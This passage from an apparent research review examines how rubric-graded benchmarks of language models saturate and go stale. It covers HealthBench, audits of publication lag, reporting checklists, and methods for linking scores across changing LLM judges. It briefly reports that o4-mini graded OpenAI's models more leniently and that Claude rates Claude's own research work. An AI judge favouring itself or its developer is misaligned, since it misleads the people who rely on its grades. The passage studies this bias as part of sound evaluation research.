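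But a concrete criterion can become too narrow. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives an example from a problem about a rectangle whose sides, *x* and *y*, add up to 24. Late in training, the rubric included the substitution *y* = 24 − *x* and the area formula 24*x* − *x*², which made it easier for a fixed judge to award partial credit. If the task is to find the largest area, a response could correctly argue that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, without using either expression. A rubric that specifies the expected result but allows any valid method would avoid this problem, though the judge would then need to recognise a valid method.

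### HealthBench and its successor

HealthBench is the best-documented case of a rubric benchmark that no longer measures progress. OpenAI's system card gives scores for six of its models on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for clinicians' questions. Both sets of scores are corrected for length, and the table also includes uncorrected HealthBench scores.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench, uncorrected | Average length of HealthBench answers (characters) | HealthBench Professional |
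| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 55.6 | 1,764 | 60.5 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the HealthBench score fell by 0.7 points and the HealthBench Professional score rose by 14.3. OpenAI believes HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the best models, a level above which scores depend more on grading errors than on ability. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, partly because gains on that benchmark have predicted gains on other tests much better in OpenAI's unpublished internal work.

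HealthBench scores are far from 100, so models still have criteria left to meet. Grading noise is one possible explanation for the plateau, since Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro F1 of only 0.709 between HealthBench's GPT-4.1 judge and physicians. Another is the length correction of 2.99 points per 500 characters, which affects the comparison between models because newer ones write much shorter answers. If the correct rate were 4 points, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead GPT-5 by 1.6 points instead of trailing by 0.7. An error of that size would explain only a small part of the plateau.

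Another possibility is that the newer models are not much better at answering questions like those in HealthBench. The physicians' preference for GPT-5.5 Instant over older models is evidence against this, although GPT-5.5 Instant isn't in the table. Having physicians and a stronger judge regrade the stored answers of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would help settle this.

OpenAI has also changed how it calculates the scores. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 introduced the length correction and an updated implementation of HealthBench. OpenAI recalculated the scores of earlier models, which lets readers distinguish changes in the models from changes in the scoring, and warned that the new scores might differ from those in older system cards.

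Scores from different laboratories are harder to compare. On HealthBench Hard, OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a length-corrected score of 33.1, while the KMed-31B report gives it 41.21, with answers of about the same length. That 8-point difference is nearly as large as the range across OpenAI's six models on that subset (25.4 to 34.7). The difference could come from the judge, the implementation or the settings used to run the model.

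### The 11-point gain on HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional shows that rubric scores can rise quickly. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49.5% for GPT-5.5, a gain of 11.0 points. The system card of the same date also reports 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol but 51.8% for GPT-5.5, a gain of 8.7 points. Neither document explains why the GPT-5.5 scores differ, though the system card's figure matches the one OpenAI published in April.

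Without the length correction, the gain in the system card is 6.9 points, from 57.2 to 64.1. The correction adds the rest because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote shorter answers. All three figures point to a clear improvement on the benchmark. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, repeats the 11.0 figure as one of several examples of rapid change, but cautions that developers' comparisons can reflect changes in prompts, tools and testing software as well as in models.

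A possible fault in the testing software for HealthBench Professional could lower scores even for capable models. The benchmark has 525 cases, selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), 115 of them include a second message from the user that refines the question. OpenAI's public reference code sends the model only the last message, but the rubric covers the whole conversation. A model tested this way would lose points for ignoring information it never received. It is unclear whether OpenAI's own scores have this problem.

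A large gain on a benchmark shows that the models changed in a way that affects their scores, but they may not be giving better medical advice. A developer that builds both the benchmark and the model may train the model towards what the rubric rewards, even unintentionally. *MDIA* raises this conflict of interest. The best way to address it would be for an independent panel of clinicians to compare GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on new cases.

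### Rubrics that change with the models

Most rubrics designed to be updated come from research on training, where a rubric that every output satisfies gives the model nothing to learn from. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write video scripts. For each request, the model wrote several scripts and an LLM judge scored them. If every script got full credit on a criterion, GPT-5.4 could replace it with one about a difference between the scripts that the remaining criteria missed. Criteria that every script failed stayed in place, because they might describe something the model had not yet learned.

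To measure the result, the researchers used 596 new requests and twelve metrics that never changed.

| Rubrics used in training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed, written for each request | 71.98 |
| Updated with checks for desired qualities | 73.96 |
| Updated with checks for observed flaws | 75.80 |
| RLER, an earlier updating method | 70.37 |
| Fixed, shared by all requests for a type of video | 72.81 |
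| Shared and updated by Tian and colleagues' method | 73.89 |
| MPO, an earlier method for updating shared rubrics | 71.61 |

The two earlier methods, which the researchers adapted to this task, did worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics. Updating a rubric can therefore make it less useful, perhaps by discarding criteria that were still working. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and graded the final scripts, which might have favoured the updated rubrics. However, people who compared scripts without knowing their source also preferred the new method's output. The experiment shows that training with updated rubrics can produce a better model, but it doesn't test whether those rubrics would measure successive models more accurately.

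Rubrics can also be updated to address new faults. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared responses during training to produce new criteria, including one against listing too many details. Such a criterion could stop a model from raising its score by padding its answers. The evidence on how the rubrics changed is descriptive, because it comes from a language model's summary.

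*SkillCoach* (2026) comes closer to testing updated rubrics as an evaluation tool. It compared rubrics for AI agents before and after revision, using a human-written account of how each task should be done. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the revised rubrics 94.33 for usability and the originals 81.53. But a language model's higher usability rating doesn't show that the revised rubrics detect improvements the old ones missed.

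*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that if a published benchmark's criteria change between two models, a higher score may reflect an easier rubric. It suggests keeping broad criteria such as factuality and safety fixed and updating only the detailed items for each task, but notes that researchers have few principled methods for deciding which criteria belong in which group. Evaluators could make the change visible by publishing separate scores for the two groups and grading older models' stored outputs with the new items.

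New items can also saturate quickly. OpenAI introduced a harder set of safety tests because its earlier ones had become "relatively saturated", and built it around cases that its existing models handled imperfectly. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed at least 93% of the tests in seven of the eight categories. Because the cases were chosen for older models' failures, some of which will have been due to chance, a new model can score higher on them without being more capable.

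None of this work tested an updated rubric as a published benchmark across several generations of frontier models, with expert judgments to confirm that the new scores tracked real gains.

### Whether answer keys do any better

Tests with answer keys also saturate. In OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with 93.6% for GPT-5.5. A perfect score would have been a gain of only 6.4 points. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose answers a program can check, the score rose from 72.5% to 83%, about the same gain as on HealthBench Professional. In these examples, the size of the gain seems to depend more on how hard the test still is for models than on how it is graded.

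An answer key can also be wrong. The FrontierMath scores are for a corrected version that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. If 5% of a key's answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 95%. An outdated rubric criterion can lower the score of a correct response in the same way.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the causes of saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected error in that gap:

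saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

The index is close to 1 when the error is much larger than the gap. For the eight models in OpenAI's system card (the six above and two smaller versions of GPT-5.6), the index is about 0.98 for HealthBench and 0.49 for HealthBench Professional. On the researchers' scale, these are "very high" and "moderate" saturation. The index is a rough guide because, by design, it treats large benchmarks as much less precise than their size implies, and because it can be high when every model does equally badly.

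Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. The researchers had expected the 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, to saturate faster than the 31 that require open-ended responses, but found no meaningful difference. The two groups differed in age, which could have hidden an effect. Open-ended responses also don't always need a rubric, since a program can test code or check a numerical answer.

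No published study appears to directly compare scoring lag across grading methods. Such a study would need outputs from several generations of models on the same tasks, graded by answer key, rubric and pairwise comparison. It would also need tasks on which experts could independently establish how much each generation had improved.

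## How old graded results are when they are published

A rubric that registers every gain still describes only the models that someone tested, and better ones may have come out before the results appear. This reporting lag, from a model's release to the publication of its results, has five parts:

1. Choosing a model, which may already be months old.
2. Collecting its outputs, which takes hours for a list of prompts but months when people have to use the model in a trial.
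3. Grading, including the time needed to recruit and train graders.
4. Analysing the grades and writing the paper.
5. Peer review and production, which preprints skip.

Few papers give enough dates to separate all five. Some do report when the models were run, which at least divides the lag into the time before testing and the time after it.

### Forty records, some with test dates

Iacono picked 40 evaluations of generative AI published between July 2025 and July 2026, and counted how many days after the release of its newest model each one was published. The median was 281 days, and the middle half fell between 75 and 478 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 evaluations, at least one tested model family had a newer public version by publication.

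These figures describe 40 records that Iacono chose for variety, so they can't show what is typical. Iacono coded the records alone and used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to help find candidates. The method also makes some studies of older models look current because one recent model was added at the end.

Iacono's published coding also lists when some of the researchers ran their models. For seven of the records, the table below splits the age of the newest model at that date. Where the coding gives only a month, the split uses the middle of that month, so it could be off by about two weeks.

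| Subject of the record | Newest model | Age at publication (days) | Before testing | After testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persian internal medicine exams | GPT-5 | 118 | 39 | 79 |
| Persian surgical exams | GPT-5 | 274 | 39 | 235 |
| Tests of creative thinking | DeepSeek-V3 | 300 | 51 | 249 |
| Predicting people's social decisions | GPT-4o | 477 | 431 | 46 |
| Diabetes guidance for patients | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 479 | 40 | 439 |
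| How GPT-4o describes the nature of science | GPT-4o | 639 | 165 | 474 |
| Tools that detect AI-written text | GPT-4o | 777 | 367 | 410 |

In six of the seven studies, most of the age built up after testing. The exception is the study of social decisions, whose researchers ran their main experiments on older models in 2023 and 2024 and checked the results on GPT-4o shortly before publication.

The first two rows cover papers with the same lead author, published in the same journal. Both papers tested the same three models in the same month, each on a different set of medical board exams, but one came out 156 days after the other. The difference probably arose during analysis, writing or review. The choice of model and the collection of outputs can't explain it, and grading probably can't either, since exam questions normally come with an answer key.

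### Distance from the frontier on the day of testing

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) ask how much weaker the models tested in published papers were than the best one available at the time. They released their audit in May 2026 and revised it in September. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and used a language model to pick out 18,574 that evaluate language models on applied tasks in medicine, law, coding and other fields.

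Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best model on the market at the time of testing. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points.

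Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 10.45 points is 8.4 to 9.0 months of progress. Over the audit's whole period, the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, which would make the gap 10 months.

These months measure progress at the frontier, not the age of the tested model, which may be older or younger. A researcher who tests the cheap version of a new model on its release day already has a gap. The choice of version matters a lot in this corpus. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most common main model in 2023, when GPT-4 was already available, and the gap between those two models alone is 12.63 points.

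### How assumed dates change the gap

Finding the best model at the time of testing requires the date of testing, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process stated one. For all the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They then repeated the calculation with other assumptions.

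| Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Months of progress at 14 to 15 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.84 | 11.9 to 12.7 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 8.4 to 9.0 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| No assumption: 746 papers with a stated date | 3.52 | 2.8 to 3.0 |

The gap shrinks as the assumed delay grows because the frontier was weaker at earlier test dates. Suppose a paper from March 2026 reports on GPT-4o. If the researchers tested it that month, they passed over every model released in 2025, but if they tested it a year earlier, they passed over far fewer. The first row is roughly the distance from the frontier on the day of publication, which is what a reader of a new paper would want to know.

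The median gap among papers with stated dates is only a third of the headline figure. The 180-day rule may allow too little time between testing and publication. The 365-day row comes close to the result from stated dates, and several of Iacono's records took eight months or more from testing to publication. Researchers who report their dates may also tend to choose newer models. Their papers aren't a random sample, since 28% of medical papers gave a date but only 5% of coding papers did. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers with stated dates would help to separate the two explanations. If their gap rose to about 10 points, the rule would be the cause, and if it stayed near 3.5, the cause would be a difference in the papers.

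The identity of the main model is also uncertain. Two human coders chose it for a sample of papers, with a kappa of 0.681. Gringras and Salahshoor had set a minimum of 0.80 in advance, so they switched to a mechanical rule that picks the highest-scoring model listed. Choosing a different listed model could raise the median to as much as 14.01. Many papers also say only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treat as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using the model that ChatGPT probably ran on at the time instead lowers the median to 9.01.

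The median gap stays above zero under all of these choices, but its size is uncertain. The gap also grew by about 4 points with each year of publication, a third of the rate at which the frontier rose. Researchers are therefore moving to better models, but more slowly than developers release them.

### Model age in medical research

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the lag between the release of the newest model named in a paper's title or abstract and the paper's publication. They collected 11,628 records on language models in medicine from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and searched each title and abstract for the names of model families. They could calculate the lag for 5,775 records, about half. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters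 (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of that rise was unavoidable. No study of ChatGPT could have a long lag in early 2023, because OpenAI had released it only a few months before. After that, a model family that gets no new versions becomes a quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that if medical researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. By switching to newer models, researchers avoided 56% of that projected increase.

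Much of the remaining lag comes from a single entry, the 2,070 records that name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT. Their median lag is eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The audit counts "ChatGPT" as the old GPT-3.5 family, but a 2026 study whose abstract mentions only ChatGPT may well have used GPT-5, so some of the measured lag probably comes from vague naming. The same problem affects the other large audit, where the alternative reading of "ChatGPT" removed about 1.4 of the 10.45 points.

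For model families still in development, the error instead understates the lag. When an abstract names GPT-4, Bin Tareaf and colleagues assume that the study used the latest GPT-4 release available when the paper came out. They chose this rule to avoid exaggerating the lag. If they assume the earliest release instead, the lag grows about twice as fast.

### Why the three figures differ

| Audit | What it measures | Records | Result |
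| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Capability gap between the tested model and the best available, on the stated or assumed date of testing | 12,668 papers in several fields | Median of 10.45 ECI points |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Time from the latest release of the newest family named in the abstract to publication | 5,775 medical records | Mean of 6.08 quarters by mid-2026 |
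| Iacono | Time from the release of the newest tested model to publication | 40 hand-picked records | Median of 281 days |

These measures can give very different results for the same study. Suppose researchers test Claude 3.7 Sonnet in September 2025 and publish in March 2026. By Iacono's method, the model is about a year old at publication, because Anthropic released it in February 2025. By Gringras and Salahshoor's method, the gap is 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress, because the model scores 142 and the best model at the time of testing, GPT-5, scores 150. By the medical audit's method, the abstract would count as naming the Claude family, and the lag would be zero because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same quarter as the paper.

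The median in Iacono's records and the median gap in *Frontier Lag* are both about nine months, but only by coincidence. Iacono's figure includes the time spent on grading, writing and review. The *Frontier Lag* figure is meant to exclude that time, because its comparison stops at the date of testing. A slow journal therefore increases Iacono's figure but doesn't change the true gap at testing, although it can distort the estimate of that gap when a paper doesn't give its testing date.

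The medical figure is also a mean, which a few studies of very old models can raise, while the other two figures are medians. The median lag for preprints in the medical data was one quarter.

### Whether careful grading causes the delay

None of the three audits can directly test whether expert grading, which is slow and expensive, is why published results are old. They don't separate studies graded with a rubric from studies graded with an answer key, and they don't record how long grading took.

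The closest evidence is Bin Tareaf and colleagues' comparison of study designs. Randomised trials are among the most careful studies in medicine, and the median trial studied a model that was seven quarters old at publication. The researchers argue that this lag reflects which models trials study rather than how long trials take. Of the trials, 62.1% named a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 15.6% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, the lag of trials differed from that of ordinary studies by only 0.02 quarters (95% interval −0.50 to 0.55).

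That last comparison includes only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that it can't rule out an effect of slow research. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because the rule about latest releases gives two studies of GPT-4 published in the same quarter the same lag, even if one team tested it a month earlier and the other two years earlier. The comparison therefore can't detect how long a trial takes, and would show no difference whether or not slow research adds to the lag.

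The 62% figure has a related weakness, because the audit can count slow research as a choice of an old model. A team that began a trial of ChatGPT in early 2023 was testing a current model, but if the trial took two years, that model family had been discontinued by the time the paper came out. Readers can distinguish slow research from an outdated choice only if the paper says when testing took place. Randomised trials did study older models, but the medical data don't establish why.

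Even if long trials cause delay, grading may be a small part of it, because trials also have to recruit participants and follow them up. Individual evaluations suggest that expert grading can be quick. At the median pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, all of that study's rubric scores would take about 120 hours, or less than two and a half hours for each of the 51 lawyers. Finding the lawyers and waiting for them to fit the work in would take much longer, but still only weeks or months.

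GDPval, with its hour-long comparisons, is stronger evidence. OpenAI published the results 49 days after releasing GPT-5, the newest model in the test. OpenAI had access to GPT-5 before the public did, which may have given it a head start, but it had no such advantage with Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days before GPT-5. OpenAI collected that model's outputs, had experts grade them and analyzed the results in about seven weeks. It could pay for many graders at once, and it didn't wait for journal publication.

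Preprints in Iacono's records were also far more current than journal articles, with a lag of 56 days compared with 395. Peer review probably explains part of the difference, but researchers who post preprints may also choose newer models. Even so, in three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

Grading may still cause delay indirectly. If a better model comes out while a paper is under review, a team with an LLM judge can grade the new model's outputs in a day. A team with human graders has to bring them back, or train new ones and show that they apply the rubric as the first group did. Many such teams will reasonably decide not to grade the new model. Only three of Iacono's 40 records clearly include a rerun of part of the evaluation on a newer model. None of the audits checked whether reruns are less common in studies with human graders.

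### Olympiad proofs graded within days and overtaken within months

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) shows that careful human grading can be fast. The team gave language models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition that requires full proofs, within hours of their release. Each model attempted every problem four times.

The four graders were former members of national olympiad teams or finalists in the selection for those teams. They practised on three problems from the year before. The competition publishes no official marking scheme, so the team wrote one for each problem. Each scheme was worth seven points and gave credit for partial progress. Two graders independently marked every solution. The first round covered six models and 144 solutions, so each grader marked 72. The first version of the paper appeared in March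 2025, the same month as the competition.

All six original models scored below 5% of the available points. Petrov and colleagues then added five more models, and four of these took the top four places. The best, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from 28 May, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. The highest score in the study had risen sixfold in about two months. The late additions kept the results current but weakened the grading somewhat, because the new models' solutions were not fully anonymous to the graders.

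The LLM judges of the time would have graded faster than the experts but much less accurately. Given the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini awarded the model QwQ an average of 23.8 points, while the experts had awarded it 1.2. o4-mini came closer to the experts overall, but it graded OpenAI's models markedly more leniently than others.

On 21 July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is also a test of written proofs. OpenAI had already claimed the same for an experimental model right after the closing ceremony, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI's model worked under human contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Petrov and colleagues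 presented their paper at a conference workshop in Vancouver the same month.

The July results don't contradict the spring scores, because the problems were different and neither of the new systems was available to the public. A comparison by Epoch AI gives a better idea of what public models could do soon afterwards. They solved more than 95% of competition problems rated 5 or below on a difficulty scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved more than two thirds of those rated 6 to 7.

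The spring results therefore remained accurate for the models tested, but the paper's broader statement that current language models were far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning was out of date within about four months because the field had advanced. Reporting lag contributed little, since the team tested strong, recent models and published almost immediately. A result that takes a year to appear, as many in Iacono's records did, may already be out of date in the same way when it is published.

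Graded solutions can remain useful after their scores are out of date. In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) released a set of expert-graded solutions to the same 2025 problems in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, to test how well language models grade proofs. As evidence of mathematical ability, the solutions are more than a year behind the frontier, but a flawed proof from 2025 can still be used to test whether a new judge notices the flaw. Ospanov and colleagues describe expert inspection as costly to scale. This is compatible with the speed of the earlier study, because four people can mark 144 solutions twice in a few days but could not mark tens of thousands that quickly.

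### A slow trial and a fast index

Some evaluations can't be quick because collecting the results takes months. A randomised trial from June to August 2025 tested whether language models help novices carry out laboratory work in biology, and its results appeared in February 2026. Grading, analysis and review took about six months, during which the frontier would have moved by about 7 ECI points at the usual rate. Faster grading could have shortened only part of that period and would not have shortened the trial itself.

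In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its model Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The August figure was only weeks old when published, much newer than almost all the results in the three audits.

Anthropic notes that it could work that fast partly because its own models made the ratings. Self-preference is an unusually serious problem here because Claude is rating Claude's work on a question in which Anthropic has an interest. A consistent bias would affect the level of the index more than its rise, but the rise could also be wrong if the ratings became more inflated as Claude's work became more polished. To test the ratings without delaying the index, outside researchers could grade a sample of the same work after each release.

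## Recording, re-running and linking scores over time

A rubric score for a superseded model is still useful if readers can tell exactly which model, rubric and graders produced it, because a change in any of them can change the score.

### What to publish with a score

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model version, as the provider names it | A product name such as "ChatGPT" covers many models |
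| Dates on which the model ran | Readers can't tell which better models existed at the time |
| Reasoning and tool settings | Readers may blame the model for a limit that the settings imposed |
| Rubric version | An edited criterion looks like a change in the model |
| Judge version and full prompt | A stricter judge looks like a worse model |
| Number of graders | Readers can't tell how much one person's habits affected the score |
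| Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion doesn't show how consistently graders apply the rubric |

Many papers omit even details about the model. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode that Gringras and Salahshoor could process in full text, only 21.2% stated whether the mode was on. Only 1.2% of papers gave every setting that applied to their model. Studies with more rigorous designs don't always report more. Among the medical studies in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data that named a model family, half of the randomised trials gave enough detail to identify the version, compared with 83.4% of comparative evaluations. Those figures come from titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version elsewhere.

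The judge's prompt matters as well as its version. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a way to tell whether a system or its judge has changed. It simulates a hidden change in scoring policy by altering the prompt while keeping the same judge model. The new prompt includes instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. A paper that gave only the judge's name would not show this change.

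### VERSIO-AI and Iacono's six practices

VERSIO-AI is a reporting checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose for papers that test language models. Version 1.2 has 13 items in four blocks:

- **Model:** (1) exact version; (2) provider and means of access; (3) dates of access or evaluation.
- **Tier and comparison:** (4) the model's place in its family and the reason for choosing it; (5) whether the claim concerns the frontier, deployed systems or a particular tier; (6) what the study compares the model with.
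- **Configuration:** (7) whether reasoning was on; (8) reasoning effort or budget; (9) tools and retrieval; (10) the software around the model and the structure of the conversation; (11) prompting strategy.
- **Evaluation and interpretation:** (12) sampling settings and number of runs; (13) whether the conclusions match the evidence, with suitable caveats.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits item 1, 5 or 7 where they apply. They estimate that covering all three would take about two sentences. But the checklist's specification bases rejection on items 1 and 3, and they acknowledge they haven't reconciled the two rules. Item 3 seems more important than item 5, because readers can judge for themselves whether a claim fits the model tested, but they can't recover a missing date. The checklist is still a draft, open to comments for 60 days.

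Iacono proposes six practices that continue after the test:

1. State what kind of claim the paper makes and how current its evidence needs to be.
2. Publish "Model Facts", a list of details such as the exact version, dates, settings, tools and judge model.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and the conclusions they might affect.
4. For important claims that are likely to change, choose in advance a small set of cases to test on a successor. Iacono calls this a sentinel bridge.
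5. Keep the original analysis and publish any update as a dated version, even if it weakens the conclusion.
6. Set a trigger for a re-run, and attach the model and date to each result instead of writing about "LLMs" in general.

The two proposals overlap mainly in Model Facts. VERSIO-AI covers the choice of model and the comparison in more detail, while Iacono's practices also include what researchers should do when the model is no longer current. REFINE, a checklist for medical studies of language models, also includes the model's release date and training data cutoff date.

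Neither VERSIO-AI nor Iacono's Model Facts fully cover rubric grading. None of VERSIO-AI's 13 item titles mentions a judge or a rubric. Model Facts include the judge model but not the rubric version, the number of graders or their agreement. Evaluators therefore have to add the missing details, and can use Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist for the agreement statistics.

Nobody has shown that either proposal improves decisions. Iacono says so, and Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate what disclosure would change. Researchers could run a simple experiment in which they give hospital buyers or policy staff the same results with and without the proposed details and compare their decisions. Researchers also can't always provide these details. Iacono filled in Model Facts for the audit's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but couldn't give an exact version because ChatGPT didn't show one.

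### Which claims need a re-run

Iacono bases the decision to re-run an evaluation on the claim, not on the age of the paper.

| Type of claim | Invented example | How quickly it ages | Suggested response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current capability or ranking | Model X writes the best legal memos | Quickly, after a major successor | Test sensitive cases on the successor |
| Behaviour of a deployed product | The chatbot refuses 5% of drug questions | Quickly, when the product or its policies change | Re-run after such a change |
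| Error patterns | The model rarely asks for missing details | Varies | Retest typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Nurses use the tool mainly for handover notes | Often slowly | Check whether the effect depends on what the model can do |

Iacono's proposed schedule has not been tested, and some findings about people could also become outdated quickly. For example, if doctors check a tool's answers carefully because it often makes mistakes, they may stop checking when a better model replaces it.

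Iacono's triggers for re-running an evaluation include the release of a major successor to the tested model, the tested model's retirement, a change in its tools and a review date set in advance. Evaluators who use rubric scores should also re-run the evaluation when the rubric or the judge changes.

Iacono suggests including difficult cases and important failures in the fourth practice's small set, but some past failures were probably due to chance, as with OpenAI's harder safety tests. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 cases, and an evaluator picks the 20 it happened to fail. The same model would pass about 16 of them on a second run, which would look like a rise from 0% to 80%. The evaluator should therefore run the old model again alongside its successor, or have experts choose the cases without seeing the results. Iacono leaves open whether such small sets predict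 the outcome of a full re-run.

### Linking scores from two judges

By the time of a re-run, the evaluator may also have changed the judge. Suppose the old judge gave the old model 60 points, and the new judge gives the new model 69 on the same tasks. To find out how much of the 9-point gain comes from the model, the evaluator has the new judge grade the old model's stored responses, and it gives them 64 points:

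shift from the judge = 64 − 60 = 4

gain from the model = 69 − 64 = 5

The evaluator needs only the old judge's stored grades for this, not access to the judge, which is useful because providers withdraw models. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), one of the 12 LLM judges became unavailable partway through the study.

The new judge shouldn't see the old grades. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) adds a random low score, supposedly from an earlier round, to the judge's prompt and concludes that such scores compromise the judge's independence. If the rubric has changed too, the new judge can grade the stored responses once with the old rubric and once with the new one, which separates the effect of changing the rubric from that of changing the judge.

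Changing the judge can shift scores a lot. Sunkavalli had different judges grade the same 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

| Change of judge | Average shift in score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

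If a school had switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' average score would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing. The newer judge was stricter in three cases and more lenient in two, so evaluators can't assume that a newer judge will give higher or lower scores.

Noticing a shift takes fewer responses than measuring it. In Sunkavalli's tests, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. For measuring a shift, the margin of error is:

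margin = 1.96 × (standard deviation of the changes in individual scores) ÷ √(number of responses)

Suppose individual scores in the worked example change with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 stored responses, the shift is 4 ± 3.9 points, so the model's share of the gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point would take about 1,500 responses. If the new judge is cheap to run, regrading all the old responses is therefore better than regrading a sample.

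### When the shift depends on quality

The 5-point gain comes from grading both models with the new judge. Concluding that the old judge would have produced the same gain requires the evaluator to assume that the 4-point shift is the same at all quality levels, including that of the new model's better responses. The evaluator must make the same assumption if the fixed set consists of other models' responses.

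Suppose the new judge adds 8 points to weak responses and nothing to strong ones. If half of the old model's responses are weak, its score rises from 60 to 64. Suppose also that the new model's responses are all strong and that it scores 69 with both judges. The gain is 5 points with the new judge and 9 with the old one. The evaluator would need human grades to decide which gain is more accurate.

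To test the assumption, the evaluator can use human grades or another independent measure to sort the fixed set into weak, middling and strong responses, then calculate the shift for each group. If the evaluator sorts by the old judge's scores instead, the top group will include responses that the old judge overrated by chance, and the new judge will tend to score those lower even if it is equally strict.

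Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that changing the grader's version does not always shift all scores equally. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score proposals for machine-learning research, and used human reviewers' scores to sort the proposals into thirds. Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on average, and the interval included zero. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. Subtracting the average shift would have left most of both differences. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 in every third, by 0.23 to 0.41, so one average is a better approximation there.

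If the shift varies with response quality, evaluators can use a separate correction for each quality level, but only if the fixed set covers every level. The old responses in the set may all be worse than the new model's. Evaluators should therefore add some of each new model's responses to the set and have the current judge grade them before switching to a new judge.

### Changes that subtraction can't repair

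A new judge may also rank responses differently or stop telling them apart. Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems with about 200 judge calls, in this order:

1. If more than half of the scores are the same, or the judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, don't use the new judge.
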